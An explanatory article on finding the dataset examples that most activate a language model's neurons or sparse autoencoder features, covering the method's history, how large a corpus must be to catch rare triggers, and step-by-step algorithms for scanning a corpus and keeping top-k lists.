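# How to find the dataset examples that most activate a neuron, and what the search costs

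## What is a maximally activating dataset example?

A maximally activating dataset example is an input from a large dataset on which a given neuron in a neural network gives one of its highest outputs. Researchers collect these inputs, or "top examples" for short, to find out what the neuron responds to. They run the network over the dataset, keep the few texts or images with the highest outputs, and look for something they have in common. If a language model neuron gives its ten highest outputs on ten passages of Korean, a reasonable first guess is that it responds to Korean text.

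The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the computation inside a trained network. Training sets the network's parameters automatically, and nobody labels the neurons. In *GLUScope*, a paper on a tool for inspecting neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) distinguish research on what makes a neuron activate from research on how the neuron then affects the model's output. The first kind, which they judge to be possibly more common, typically starts from top examples.

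### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "nappies", which is split into the tokens "n", "app" and "ies". A space usually belongs to the token after it, so " the" with a leading space and "the" without one are different tokens.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer consists of attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

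An MLP expands the vector at a position into a longer list of numbers, often four times as long, applies a simple function to those numbers, and then projects the result back to the original length. A neuron is one entry in the longer list, and its activation is the value of that entry after the function is applied. The model Geva and colleagues studied has vectors of 1,024 numbers and 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 layers, for a total of 65,536 neurons.

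For a single neuron the arithmetic is short. Let r be the vector that the layer reads at some position. Then

a = f(w_in · r)

where a is the activation, w_in is the neuron's own list of input weights and f is the activation function. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero; GELU, another common choice, is a smooth approximation of it. The neuron then contributes

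a · w_out

to the output of the layer, where w_out is a second list of weights. The MLP's whole output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. Some models also add constants called biases, as in the version of the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through an example with three inputs: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so ReLU sets its activation to zero.

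There is reason to study these entries one at a time, even though a pattern could be spread over many of them, because the function f usually acts on each entry separately. This gives the individual entries a special status, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. They think it makes a match between single neurons and meaningful patterns plausible but not guaranteed.

### From activations to a ranked list

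A neuron has one activation per token position, so a text of 500 tokens yields 500 numbers. To rank texts, a researcher has to reduce these to a single number, and the usual choice is the largest:

score(text) = the maximum of a over all token positions in the text

The neuron's top examples are the k texts with the highest scores, where the researcher chooses k. The table shows invented activations for a neuron on four texts of four tokens each, with k = 2.

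| Text | Activation at each token | Score (maximum) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the bank today | 0.1, 0.0, 1.2, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| The river bank flooded | 0.0, 1.1, 4.1, 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Boats lined the bank | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| River water rose fast | 1.6, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The top examples are "The river bank flooded" and "Boats lined the bank". Both peak on "bank", so a reasonable guess is that the neuron responds to that word when it means the edge of a river. Ranking by average activation would have put "River water rose fast" second and suggested that the neuron responds to rivers in general. The maximum suits neurons that respond strongly at one position in a long text, because an average would dilute that response with hundreds of low activations. The position of the maximum also shows which token to examine. In a model that reads from left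 to right, the activation at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "flooded" cannot have contributed to the 4.1 on "bank".

Researchers differ on what counts as one example. Geva and colleagues rank sentence prefixes, so "I love dogs" supplies three candidates ("I", "I love" and "I love dogs"), and one sentence can take several places in the list. Gerstner and Schütze allow each text only once per list of 16, however many of its tokens score highly.

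Many recent models also require a decision about sign. Llama, OLMo and Gemma use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two lists of input weights. In Llama and OLMo the activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r)

where Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a list of the highest values covers only part of what the neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze therefore keep separate lists for the four combinations of signs that the two inner products can take.

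The website Neuroscope, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, shows the top examples for neuron 456 in one of his one-layer language models. In these examples, the neuron activates strongly on the token " the" when it follows " love", in texts that look like readers' comments on craft blogs. The examples fit at least two explanations. The neuron may respond to the two words alone, with craft blogs at the top because their readers write "love the" so often, or it may also depend on the comments' tone. Running the model on a legal contract with "love the" inserted would help to tell these apart.

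Nanda's model uses the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function that Elhage and colleagues introduced. SoLU multiplies each number in the layer by a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger for larger numbers, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, it turns the inputs 4, 1, 4, 1 into roughly 2, 0, 2, 0. Because a SoLU neuron's activation depends on the other neurons in its layer, a = f(w_in · r) no longer describes it exactly. The search works as before because it uses only the activation, regardless of how the model computed it.

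### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Image networks have such neurons too, but they seem to be more common in language models. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* rates the idea that each neuron represents one property of the input as mostly true of InceptionV1, a well-studied image network, and at best slightly true of transformers.

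One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so most properties have to share neurons. This is probably not the full explanation. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case in which sharing helps even without crowding. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and the data contain four equally common and mutually exclusive patterns, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

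Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a longer list of numbers, under a penalty that keeps most of that list at zero for any given input. Each entry in the list is a feature, and it corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, in general a mixture of many neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP with 512 neurons and concentrated on a version with 4,096 features. They compute the value of feature i as

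f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

where x is the vector of neuron activations, W_e holds the learned weights, and b_d and b_e are biases. This is again one number per token position. The score and the ranking carry over without any change, and the paper presents its features to readers through their top examples, as others do with neurons.

Neurons are still worth studying, even though researchers can now study features. Gerstner and Schütze cite several 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders did not always outperform simpler baselines, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* describes the gap in interpretability as small.

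### Where the method came from

The search began with image networks. Feucht and Bau recount that in 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed understanding a unit through the input that maximises its output, though he computed that input by optimisation rather than looking for it in a dataset. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that a single ideal input reveals nothing about the range of inputs that a unit responds to. For each of a random selection of feature maps, they showed the nine strongest activations across a set of ImageNet photographs. A feature map is the grid of outputs from one filter as it slides over an image, and is treated here as a neuron. Next to each image patch they printed a reconstruction of the structure within it that had caused the activation. For one map, the nine patches seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions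 showed that it responded to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus credit Donahue and colleagues, in work of the same year, with displaying the dataset patches that caused strong activations.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), by Ross Girshick and colleagues, described a simpler procedure. They computed one unit's activation on about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions by activation, removed overlapping ones and displayed the top 16. Researchers now use the same method on different data. One of the units fired on both dog faces and arrays of dots, an early example of what researchers now call a polysemantic neuron.

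Researchers next studied text, though not yet with ranked lists. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks, an older type, to read *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code one character at a time. They coloured running text by the value of a single memory cell. One cell's value started high on each new line and fell until the line ended, while other cells switched on inside quotation marks or brackets. Unlike a ranking, coloured text also shows where the cell is inactive, but somebody has to pick the passage first.

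Geva and colleagues applied the ranked list to the MLP neurons of a transformer. They sampled 160 neurons, computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the model's training text, and gave the top 25 prefixes for each neuron to graduate students, who looked for patterns. Some papers still use their terms "key" for w_in, "value" for w_out, and "memory coefficient" for the activation.

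Two years later Elhage and colleagues used top examples to test whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand. Evaluators drawn from the paper's authors spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 text snippets with the strong activations shaded red. They did not know which model the neuron came from. A neuron passed if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons passed, against about 60% of SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer model the gap was smaller, at 33% against 42%. The authors have since become more pessimistic about the measure because it covers only strong activations.

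In the one-layer model, a guess about what a neuron detects could also be checked against its output weights, w_out, because the neuron directly affects the next-token prediction. One neuron's top examples were all base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, as expected of a base64 detector.

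Later work has made such lists for larger public models. For example, *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* released a dataset of text snippets that strongly activate the MLP neurons of Meta's Llama-3-8B.

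## What does a corpus reveal that hand-chosen prompts miss, and how large must it be?

Researchers commonly form a hypothesis about a neuron in one of two ways. They can start with a property that the model probably represents, such as whether a text is in French, write some prompts that have the property and some that lack it, and look for neurons that respond only when it is present. Or they can search a corpus for the examples that most activate a neuron and form a hypothesis after reading them.

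Neel Nanda is more excited about a corpus than about hand-chosen prompts because it can surprise him. Prompts written to test a prediction can confirm or refute it, but they are unlikely to reveal a property that nobody had in mind. Few people would have thought to look for a neuron that responds to " the" after " love".

### What hand-chosen prompts are good for

Prompts are quick to write and run, need no infrastructure beyond the model, and let the researcher change one thing at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, using sparse autoencoders with between 1 million and 34 million features. These were too many to read through, so they searched mainly with targeted prompts. One feature fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a short Python function. It also fired on similar bugs in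 C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. More prompts showed that it fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. From these results and the feature's top examples, they concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

Prompts can also suggest that a concept has no feature, which is hard to learn from top examples. Templeton and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features with the highest activations on the last token and checked whether any of them was specific to the concept. They found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all the boroughs.

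A single prompt is rarely enough to identify a concept's feature, because the features that respond most strongly often concern the prompt's punctuation, its syntax or a particular word. Templeton and colleagues therefore kept only features that were active on every prompt in a set, and often required them to be inactive on a set of contrasting prompts.

The number of prompts matters because a model has so many neurons that some will seem to detect a property by chance. With five texts that have the property and five that don't, an unrelated neuron may still activate most strongly on the five that have it. If its activations fall in random order, the probability of this is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five texts out of ten. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, which has 65,536 neurons, about 260 would do this by chance. With ten texts of each kind, the probability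 drops to 1 in 184,756, and fewer than one neuron should do so by chance.

Adding more prompts does not help if the texts with the property also share something else. This is a particular risk with artificial phrases. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* that such phrases are often ungrammatical, and a neuron may respond to an oddity such as repetition instead of the intended concept.

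Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared short prompts with corpus examples on 100 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A second language model described each feature, starting either from corpus examples or from the feature's responses to short prompts, each made up of a start-of-text marker and one token from Gemma's vocabulary. It then revised the description over up to ten rounds. To score a description, a language model wrote prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not. The score combines the share of each group that behaved as predicted.

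| Starting evidence | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus examples | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Short prompts | 72.7% | 88.5% |

Corpus examples gave better results at first, but revision removed most of the difference. For a single feature, the model processed about 0.59 million token positions with the short prompts and 4.72 million with the corpus, although one pass over a corpus serves all the features at once. In some cases the prompts revealed activating tokens missing from the available corpus examples.

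The one-token prompts cover the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to guess the right word. The result therefore does not show that a person with a few good ideas would do nearly as well. These prompts are best suited to features that respond to particular tokens. They would miss the trigger for a feature that responds to "bank" only after "river", and a person or system would have to think to add the context. Liu and colleagues let their system do this during revision.

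### An early test of the corpus approach

Top examples can supply hypotheses only if people can find patterns in them. Geva and colleagues ran an early test of this by giving top examples to graduate students. The model had 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer.

For each neuron, one student had to identify patterns that occurred in at least three of the neuron's 25 prefixes, describe each pattern, and mark the prefixes that contained it. The student also classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

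The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often ended in the same word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16.

The paper prints the full list of 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5, and 21 of them end in "press". The neuron responds to the word both as a verb for pushing a button ("It requires players to press") and as a noun for the news media ("At post-game press", "The company receives bad press"). The student also noted a weaker pattern in four prefixes about the press or news, three of which also end in "press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern, and two of those end in "switched". A researcher looking for a journalism neuron might have found this one with hand-written prompts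 about newspapers and missed that it also responds to the verb.

The experiment is good evidence that top examples tend to share something people can recognise, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are right. Only one person annotated each neuron, so the experiment can't show whether two people would have seen the same patterns. The paper argues that three matching prefixes would be unlikely in a random sample, but it does not report giving the students random lists for comparison, and a few random prefixes could easily share an ending as common as "the". The students also saw only the examples that activated each neuron most.

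### How much text does a rare trigger need?

A corpus can reveal a pattern only if it contains the pattern, and preferably more than once. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen token position contains a neuron's trigger, meaning the pattern that activates it most strongly. A sample of N positions then contains pN cases on average, and the probability that it contains none is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

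The table shows this calculation for a trigger that occurs once in a million tokens. The last column uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| Tokens in the sample | Expected cases | Probability of no case | Probability of 20 or more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% | practically 0 |
| 4.2 million | 4.2 | 1.5% | practically 0 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
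| 20 million | 20 | practically 0 | 53% |
| 30 million | 30 | practically 0 | 98% |

Fifty short prompts contain roughly a thousand tokens in total, and if they were random text, they would almost certainly miss the trigger. A scan of 4.2 million tokens would probably contain it, but only about four times. In a list of the top 20 examples, the other 16 would be text that activates the neuron less strongly, and a reader could mistake that text for the main pattern. Geva and colleagues required three matching examples to identify a pattern, and a scan of this size would meet that requirement about 79% of the time. A scan of about 30 million tokens would have a high probability of filling all 20 places with examples of the trigger.

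Rarer triggers require a larger corpus. If a trigger occurs with probability p at each token, about 3/p tokens give a 95% chance of at least one case, and about 30/p tokens give a 98% chance of 20 or more.

Public scans are often at the lower end of this range. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes top examples, lists 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each (about 4.7 million tokens) for one set of Gemma 2 2B features, and 24,576 prompts of the same length (about 3.1 million tokens) for a set of GPT-2 Small features. WikiText-103 has over 100 million tokens, so it would contain about 100 cases of a trigger that occurs once per million tokens.

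How rare triggers are depends on what the researcher studies. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so only the strongest activations are scarce. Sparse autoencoder features are silent most of the time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B, and found that 15% of the features never fired over 10 million tokens. It also found that 30% fired no more than 200 times, which is at most once per 50,000 tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have at least a 98% chance of missing any given feature in that 30%. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the shares fell to 1% and 15%, so the choice of corpus accounts for some of the apparent rarity.

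Even 10 million tokens can be too few to tell a rare feature from a useless one. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it never activates in a sample of that size, and about 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead. Many of these are probably failures of training, which the researchers expect to reduce with better procedures. But a feature whose trigger occurs on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never activating in such a sample. If the trigger occurs once in a billion tokens, the chance is 99%, and collecting 20 examples would take about 30 billion tokens.

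These calculations assume that cases are independent, which is not true of real text. An article that mentions Swaziland once will probably mention it again. If a trigger always came in groups of five within one document, a scan of 4.2 million tokens would still contain 4.2 cases on average, but from only 0.84 documents. The probability of missing the trigger would rise from 1.5% to 43%. For topical patterns, the number of documents is therefore a better guide than the number of tokens.

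The calculations also assume a random sample, which hand-chosen prompts are not. A researcher who suspects that a neuron responds to Swaziland can write ten sentences about Swaziland in a few minutes, however rare the word is in ordinary text. Those few prompts can do better than millions of tokens of random text, so the 99.9% applies only to triggers that the researcher has not thought of.

### Has the list settled?

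Adding text to a corpus can raise a neuron's recorded maximum but never lower it. If the new text comes from the same source, doubling a corpus of any size has a 50% chance of replacing the top example, because the highest activation is equally likely to be in the old text or the new. By the same reasoning, each doubling replaces about half of a top-20 list, so the texts on the list keep changing even when the corpus is very large.

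As a corpus grows, the top activation scores usually change less than the texts that produce them. If a neuron's activations followed a normal distribution, one token in a million would lie at least 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 100 million at least 5.61, so a corpus 100 times as large would raise the typical maximum by less than a fifth. The increase would be greater for a distribution with more extreme values. The maximum can also jump when the larger corpus includes a rare trigger that the smaller one lacked.

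The recorded maximum is also no guide to how high the activation could go. Baeumel and colleagues examined 924 units in BERT, an older language model, where a unit is one entry in a layer's output. When they tried every word in the vocabulary as a one-word input, the highest activation for each unit averaged 1.28. Input vectors they computed by optimisation gave an average of 42.5. But those vectors do not correspond to real words, so the gap does not mean that ordinary text could reach such values.

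The pattern that the top examples share can stabilize once the corpus is large enough. To check this, a researcher can split the corpus into two random halves, make a top-k list from each, and ask someone who does not know which half is which to describe both lists. The split should be by document, so that repeated mentions in one article do not end up in both halves. The lists will have no documents in common, but their descriptions should match and their lowest scores should be similar. If one list shows a pattern that the other lacks, the corpus is probably too small.

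The test is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a trigger occurs once in a million tokens and the corpus has 4.2 million, there is about a 21% chance that exactly one half contains it, and the reader may then notice the difference between the lists. If the trigger occurs once in 100 million tokens, there is about a 96% chance that neither half contains it, and the lists can agree perfectly without it. Two halves of one corpus can also agree with each other but differ from another corpus. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), switching between two image datasets gave 69 of 123 neurons very different labels.

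The closest published checks on corpus size measure related quantities, not lists of top examples. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) examined which pairs of features in neighbouring layers fire on the same tokens. It counted a pair as never firing together if it did so 10 times or fewer. For one pair of layers, at least 96% of feature pairs met this definition after 2 million tokens, but only 86% did after 10 million. Going from 10 million to 100 million changed little, as the sets of pairs with no computable correlation overlapped by 97.7%, and the study used 10 million. That figure does not carry over to top examples, because a correlation is an average over many tokens, while a top example depends on a few extreme ones.

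*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used small corpora of 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens each, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. A language model described each feature, and another scored the description. Repeating the evaluation with a different random draw of activating examples from the same corpus changed which features scored highest. On three of the four scoring methods, the new top 10 or 20 overlapped with the earlier ones about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so they did not reveal this instability. The study ranked features, not texts, so it does not show that top-example lists are equally unstable, but it suggests that a conclusion about a single feature can depend heavily on which examples are in the sample.

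*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) analyses methods that label neurons in image networks by choosing from a fixed list of concepts. One common measure of fit is AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. The paper's error bound for AUROC implies that a concept present in one image out of 1,000 needs about 48 times as many images as a concept present in one out of 20 to reach the same bound. To see how much a label depends on the sample, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap: they draw many new datasets at random from the original, with repeats, and label the neuron again on each, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of one. The same procedure would work for top examples if the researcher resampled whole documents, though it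 could not supply a trigger that the original corpus lacks.

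## How does the search work, step by step?

The obvious way to find top examples is to store every activation and sort them at the end, but there are too many. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a corpus of 20 million tokens produces about 9.2 trillion activations. A scan instead reads the corpus once, one batch at a time, and keeps only the k best examples so far for each neuron. On one machine the steps are:

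1. Split the corpus into tokens and cut it into numbered windows of, say, 256 tokens.
2. Run the model on a batch of windows.
3. Read each MLP layer's activations as the model computes them.
4. For each neuron and window, find the highest activation and its position.
5. Merge these scores into the neuron's list of the k best so far.
6. After the last batch, save the score, window number and position of every entry.
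7. Look up the text of those windows and run the model on them again to get the activation at each token.

### Reading the activations

Step 3 uses a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model's computation. *The Hook System*, part of the documentation for TransformerLens, a Python library for studying language models, explains how to attach one. The researcher supplies a function and the name of a location, and the function receives the numbers at that location. In an MLP layer, there is one number for each window, position and neuron. If the function returns nothing, the model continues with the original numbers, as a scan requires. TransformerLens can also skip calculating next-token predictions, which a scan doesn't use.

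Older TransformerLens scripts may need a small change. The new default model class, TransformerBridge, has different names for many hook locations than the original class, HookedTransformer, which is now legacy. A compatibility mode makes the old names work.

Finding the maximum inside the hook saves a lot of memory. For a batch of 32 windows of 256 tokens, the activations of one Llama-3.1-8B layer take up 235 MB at two bytes each, and those of all 32 layers take up 7.5 GB. The maxima for the whole model take up only 29 MB, plus the space for their positions. TransformerLens also has a simpler function, run_with_cache, which by default keeps all the intermediate activations until the run ends. This is convenient for a single prompt but wastes memory in a scan.

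### The algorithm

In pseudocode, steps 2 to 6 are:

```
for each layer:
    best[layer] = k empty entries per neuron, with score −∞

for each batch of windows:
    run the model, and in each layer's hook:
        A = copy of the activations      # windows × positions × neurons
        A[positions to ignore] = −∞
        score, position = maximum of A over positions
        new = (score, window number, position)
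        best[layer] = for each neuron, the k highest-scoring
                      entries of best[layer] and new together

save best
```

The copy in the hook is necessary because writing −∞ into the original activations would change the rest of the model's computation.

The next table gives invented activations for two neurons on four windows of three tokens. Each batch has two windows, and k = 2.

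| Batch | Window | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2, 1.9, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.7 | 3.1, 0.2, 2.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3, 0.2, 2.6 | 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.1, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |

After each batch, the lists contain these entries:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| After batch 1 | 1.9 (window 1, position 2); 0.7 (window 2, position 3) | 3.1 (window 2, position 1); 0.3 (window 1, position 2) |
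| After batch 2 | 2.6 (window 3, position 3); 1.9 (window 1, position 2) | 3.1 (window 2, position 1); 0.9 (window 3, position 2) |

In the second batch, window 3 enters both lists and window 4 enters neither. The second-highest activation overall for neuron B is the 2.8 in window 2, but it does not appear in neuron B's list because the search keeps only the maximum from each window.

The search gives the same result as storing all the scores and sorting them at the end, because an entry drops out of a list only when k entries with equal or higher scores are already there. The order of the batches matters only when scores are tied. For the same reason, several machines can each scan part of the corpus and merge their lists afterwards. The method finds only the highest-scoring examples, so a scan that will also supply examples for stratified sampling has to keep a separate random sample from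 each lower band of scores.

### Recovering the text

Each saved entry contains three numbers, so it takes 12 bytes if each number uses four bytes. The lists for n neurons take 12nk bytes, regardless of corpus size. For Llama-3.1-8B with k = 20, that is 110 MB.

The entries do not contain any text, so the researcher has to look up the windows by number. To colour the other tokens by activation, as most websites do, the researcher also has to run the model on the windows again. Running each window once and recording the activations of all the neurons whose lists include it takes less compute than running it separately for each neuron. A corpus of 20 million tokens has only about 78,000 windows of 256 tokens, while the lists have 9.2 million entries, so the average window appears in 117 of them. If only a few neurons are of interest, the researcher can generate their pages on demand. Gerstner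 and Schütze publish pages for a few selected neurons and provide code for making more. Each page takes 30 to 60 seconds to generate from the saved lists.

The second run should use the whole window, because a shorter excerpt could omit context that contributed to the activation. The recomputed peak should match the saved score apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the script has probably loaded the wrong window or treated the first token differently.

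Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI, avoids the second run. EleutherAI's guide to the library, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describes a scan that saves the activations of sparse autoencoder features, their locations and the tokens, then rebuilds the surrounding text afterwards. This is practical because most features are zero at any given position, leaving relatively few values to save.

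### Ways to keep the running list

The pseudocode joins the old lists to the new scores and selects the k highest for all n neurons at once. This batched top-k suits a GPU, which is fast at applying one operation to many numbers. Let B be the number of windows in a batch and N the number in the corpus. Merging one batch takes time roughly proportional to n(k + B), so merging all the batches takes time roughly proportional to nN(1 + k/B). With k = 20, going through the old lists again adds 63% to the merging time for batches of 32 windows, but only 8% for batches of 256.

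A heap is a data structure that keeps the smallest of its k entries at the front. With one heap per neuron, each new score needs a single comparison with that entry, and only a higher score triggers a replacement, which takes about log₂ k steps. Replacements are rare. If the windows come in random order, the i-th window enters a neuron's list with probability k/i (once i is larger than k), so the expected number of entries over the whole scan is about

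k(1 + ln(N/k))

For k = 20 and a million windows, this is 236. Nearly all the work is in the failed comparisons, and a search of Llama-3.1-8B would need about 459 billion of them. Making them one at a time in Python is slow. Compiled code can be much faster, but heaps are still poorly suited to GPUs.

A threshold filter makes the same comparisons for a whole batch in one operation. It stores the k-th highest score so far for each neuron as a threshold and merges only the scores that exceed it into that neuron's list. After 100,000 windows, a new score has a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing when k = 20. A batch of 32 windows gives 14.7 million scores for Llama-3.1-8B, and only about 2,900 would pass. The filter removes few scores at the start of a scan, when the thresholds are still low. The thresholds have to rise as the lists improve, since a threshold fixed in advance could leave one neuron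 with three examples and another with thousands.

| Method | Approximate time for the whole scan | Memory besides the lists and new scores |
|---|---|---|
| Batched top-k | nN(1 + k/B) | a joined copy, n(k + B) entries |
| Heap per neuron | nN comparisons, plus about k(1 + ln(N/k)) replacements per neuron | almost none |
| Threshold filter | nN comparisons, plus merging the scores that pass | n thresholds and the scores that pass |

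All three methods give the same lists apart from ties, and for most scans it doesn't much matter which one you use. Running Llama-3.1-8B on one window of 256 tokens takes about 4 trillion arithmetic operations. Finding the maxima takes another 117 million comparisons, and merging them takes perhaps a million, although moving the numbers through memory takes more time than you would expect from these counts. A batched top-k is the easiest to write and a sensible default.

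Memory can become a problem with very large sparse autoencoders. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features, and its lists for k = 20 would take up 8.2 GB. In such cases, the scan can process the features in groups. Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), a tool that builds pages for sparse autoencoder features, has separate settings for the number of features per group and tokens per forward pass.

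### Which activation to rank, and with which sign

A hook can read a neuron's value before or after its activation function. For ReLU, both values rank windows in the same order wherever the output is positive. But if the output is positive on fewer than k windows, arbitrary windows with zero output fill the rest of the list. Ranking by the value before ReLU would still order those windows by how close they came to activating the neuron.

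GELU also preserves the order of the highest inputs, but not the lowest. Its lowest output is about −0.17, for an input of about −0.75, and its output returns towards zero as the input becomes more negative. The examples with the lowest outputs would therefore be those with mildly negative inputs, not strongly negative ones.

In a gated MLP, even the top of the list can depend on whether tokens are ranked by gate value or by final activation. Suppose a neuron's gate value, w_gate · r, is 5 on one token and 2 on another, and its second factor, w_in · r, is 0.1 on the first and 3 on the second. The first token has the higher gate value, but its final activation is 0.5, against 5.3 for the second. The final activation is usually the better choice because it determines how much the neuron adds to the layer's output. In TransformerLens' older naming scheme, which Gerstner and Schütze follow, the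 final activation is hook_post, the gate value is hook_pre, and the second factor is hook_pre_linear.

Because activations in a gated MLP can be strongly negative, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, made two lists for each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the most positive activations and one of the most negative. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations in texts about the Pacific Northwest, such as a trip to Portland and fishing in Puget Sound, and its most positive activations in texts that mention the "east coast" or the "eastern sierra". The positive list alone would suggest a neuron for eastern places and hide the contrast with the west. A single list ranked by absolute value would mix the two groups, and the group with stronger activations could crowd out the other.

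Lists of the highest and lowest activations can still miss a pattern, because a positive activation can come from two positive factors or from two negative ones. Gerstner and Schütze found an example in neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose output weights point towards the word "again". Its highest activations, up to 3.48, occur when both factors are positive and show no obvious pattern. Its lowest, down to −5.12, occur when only the gate value is positive, and the next word is then usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both factors are negative, the activation often occurs where "again" would be a plausible next word, for example on "once". These activations never exceed 1.58, so a list of the highest values would not include them.

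This weakness comes from the activation function. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so when the gate value is negative, the second factor has to be below about −5.6 to produce an activation of 1.58. Examples with a negative gate value will therefore usually rank below those with a positive one, even if they show the clearest pattern. Gerstner and Schütze avoid this by keeping separate lists for the four sign combinations. For each combination, they make one list each for the final activation, the second factor, the gate value before Swish and the gate value after it. With 16 examples per list, this makes 256 entries per neuron, compared with 32 for one positive and one negative list. For most purposes, four lists of final activations would be enough. Sparse autoencoder features that end in ReLU are never negative and need only one list.

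### How to cut the text into windows

The window length determines how much context the model has. The average position has about 64 tokens before it in a 128-token window and about 512 in a 1,024-token window. A neuron that depends on something several paragraphs earlier can activate only in the longer windows. But longer windows give fewer candidates from the same amount of text, because each window supplies one score per neuron. A researcher can guarantee some context by running 128-token windows and ranking only the last 64 positions, although this halves the number of positions searched for the same computation.

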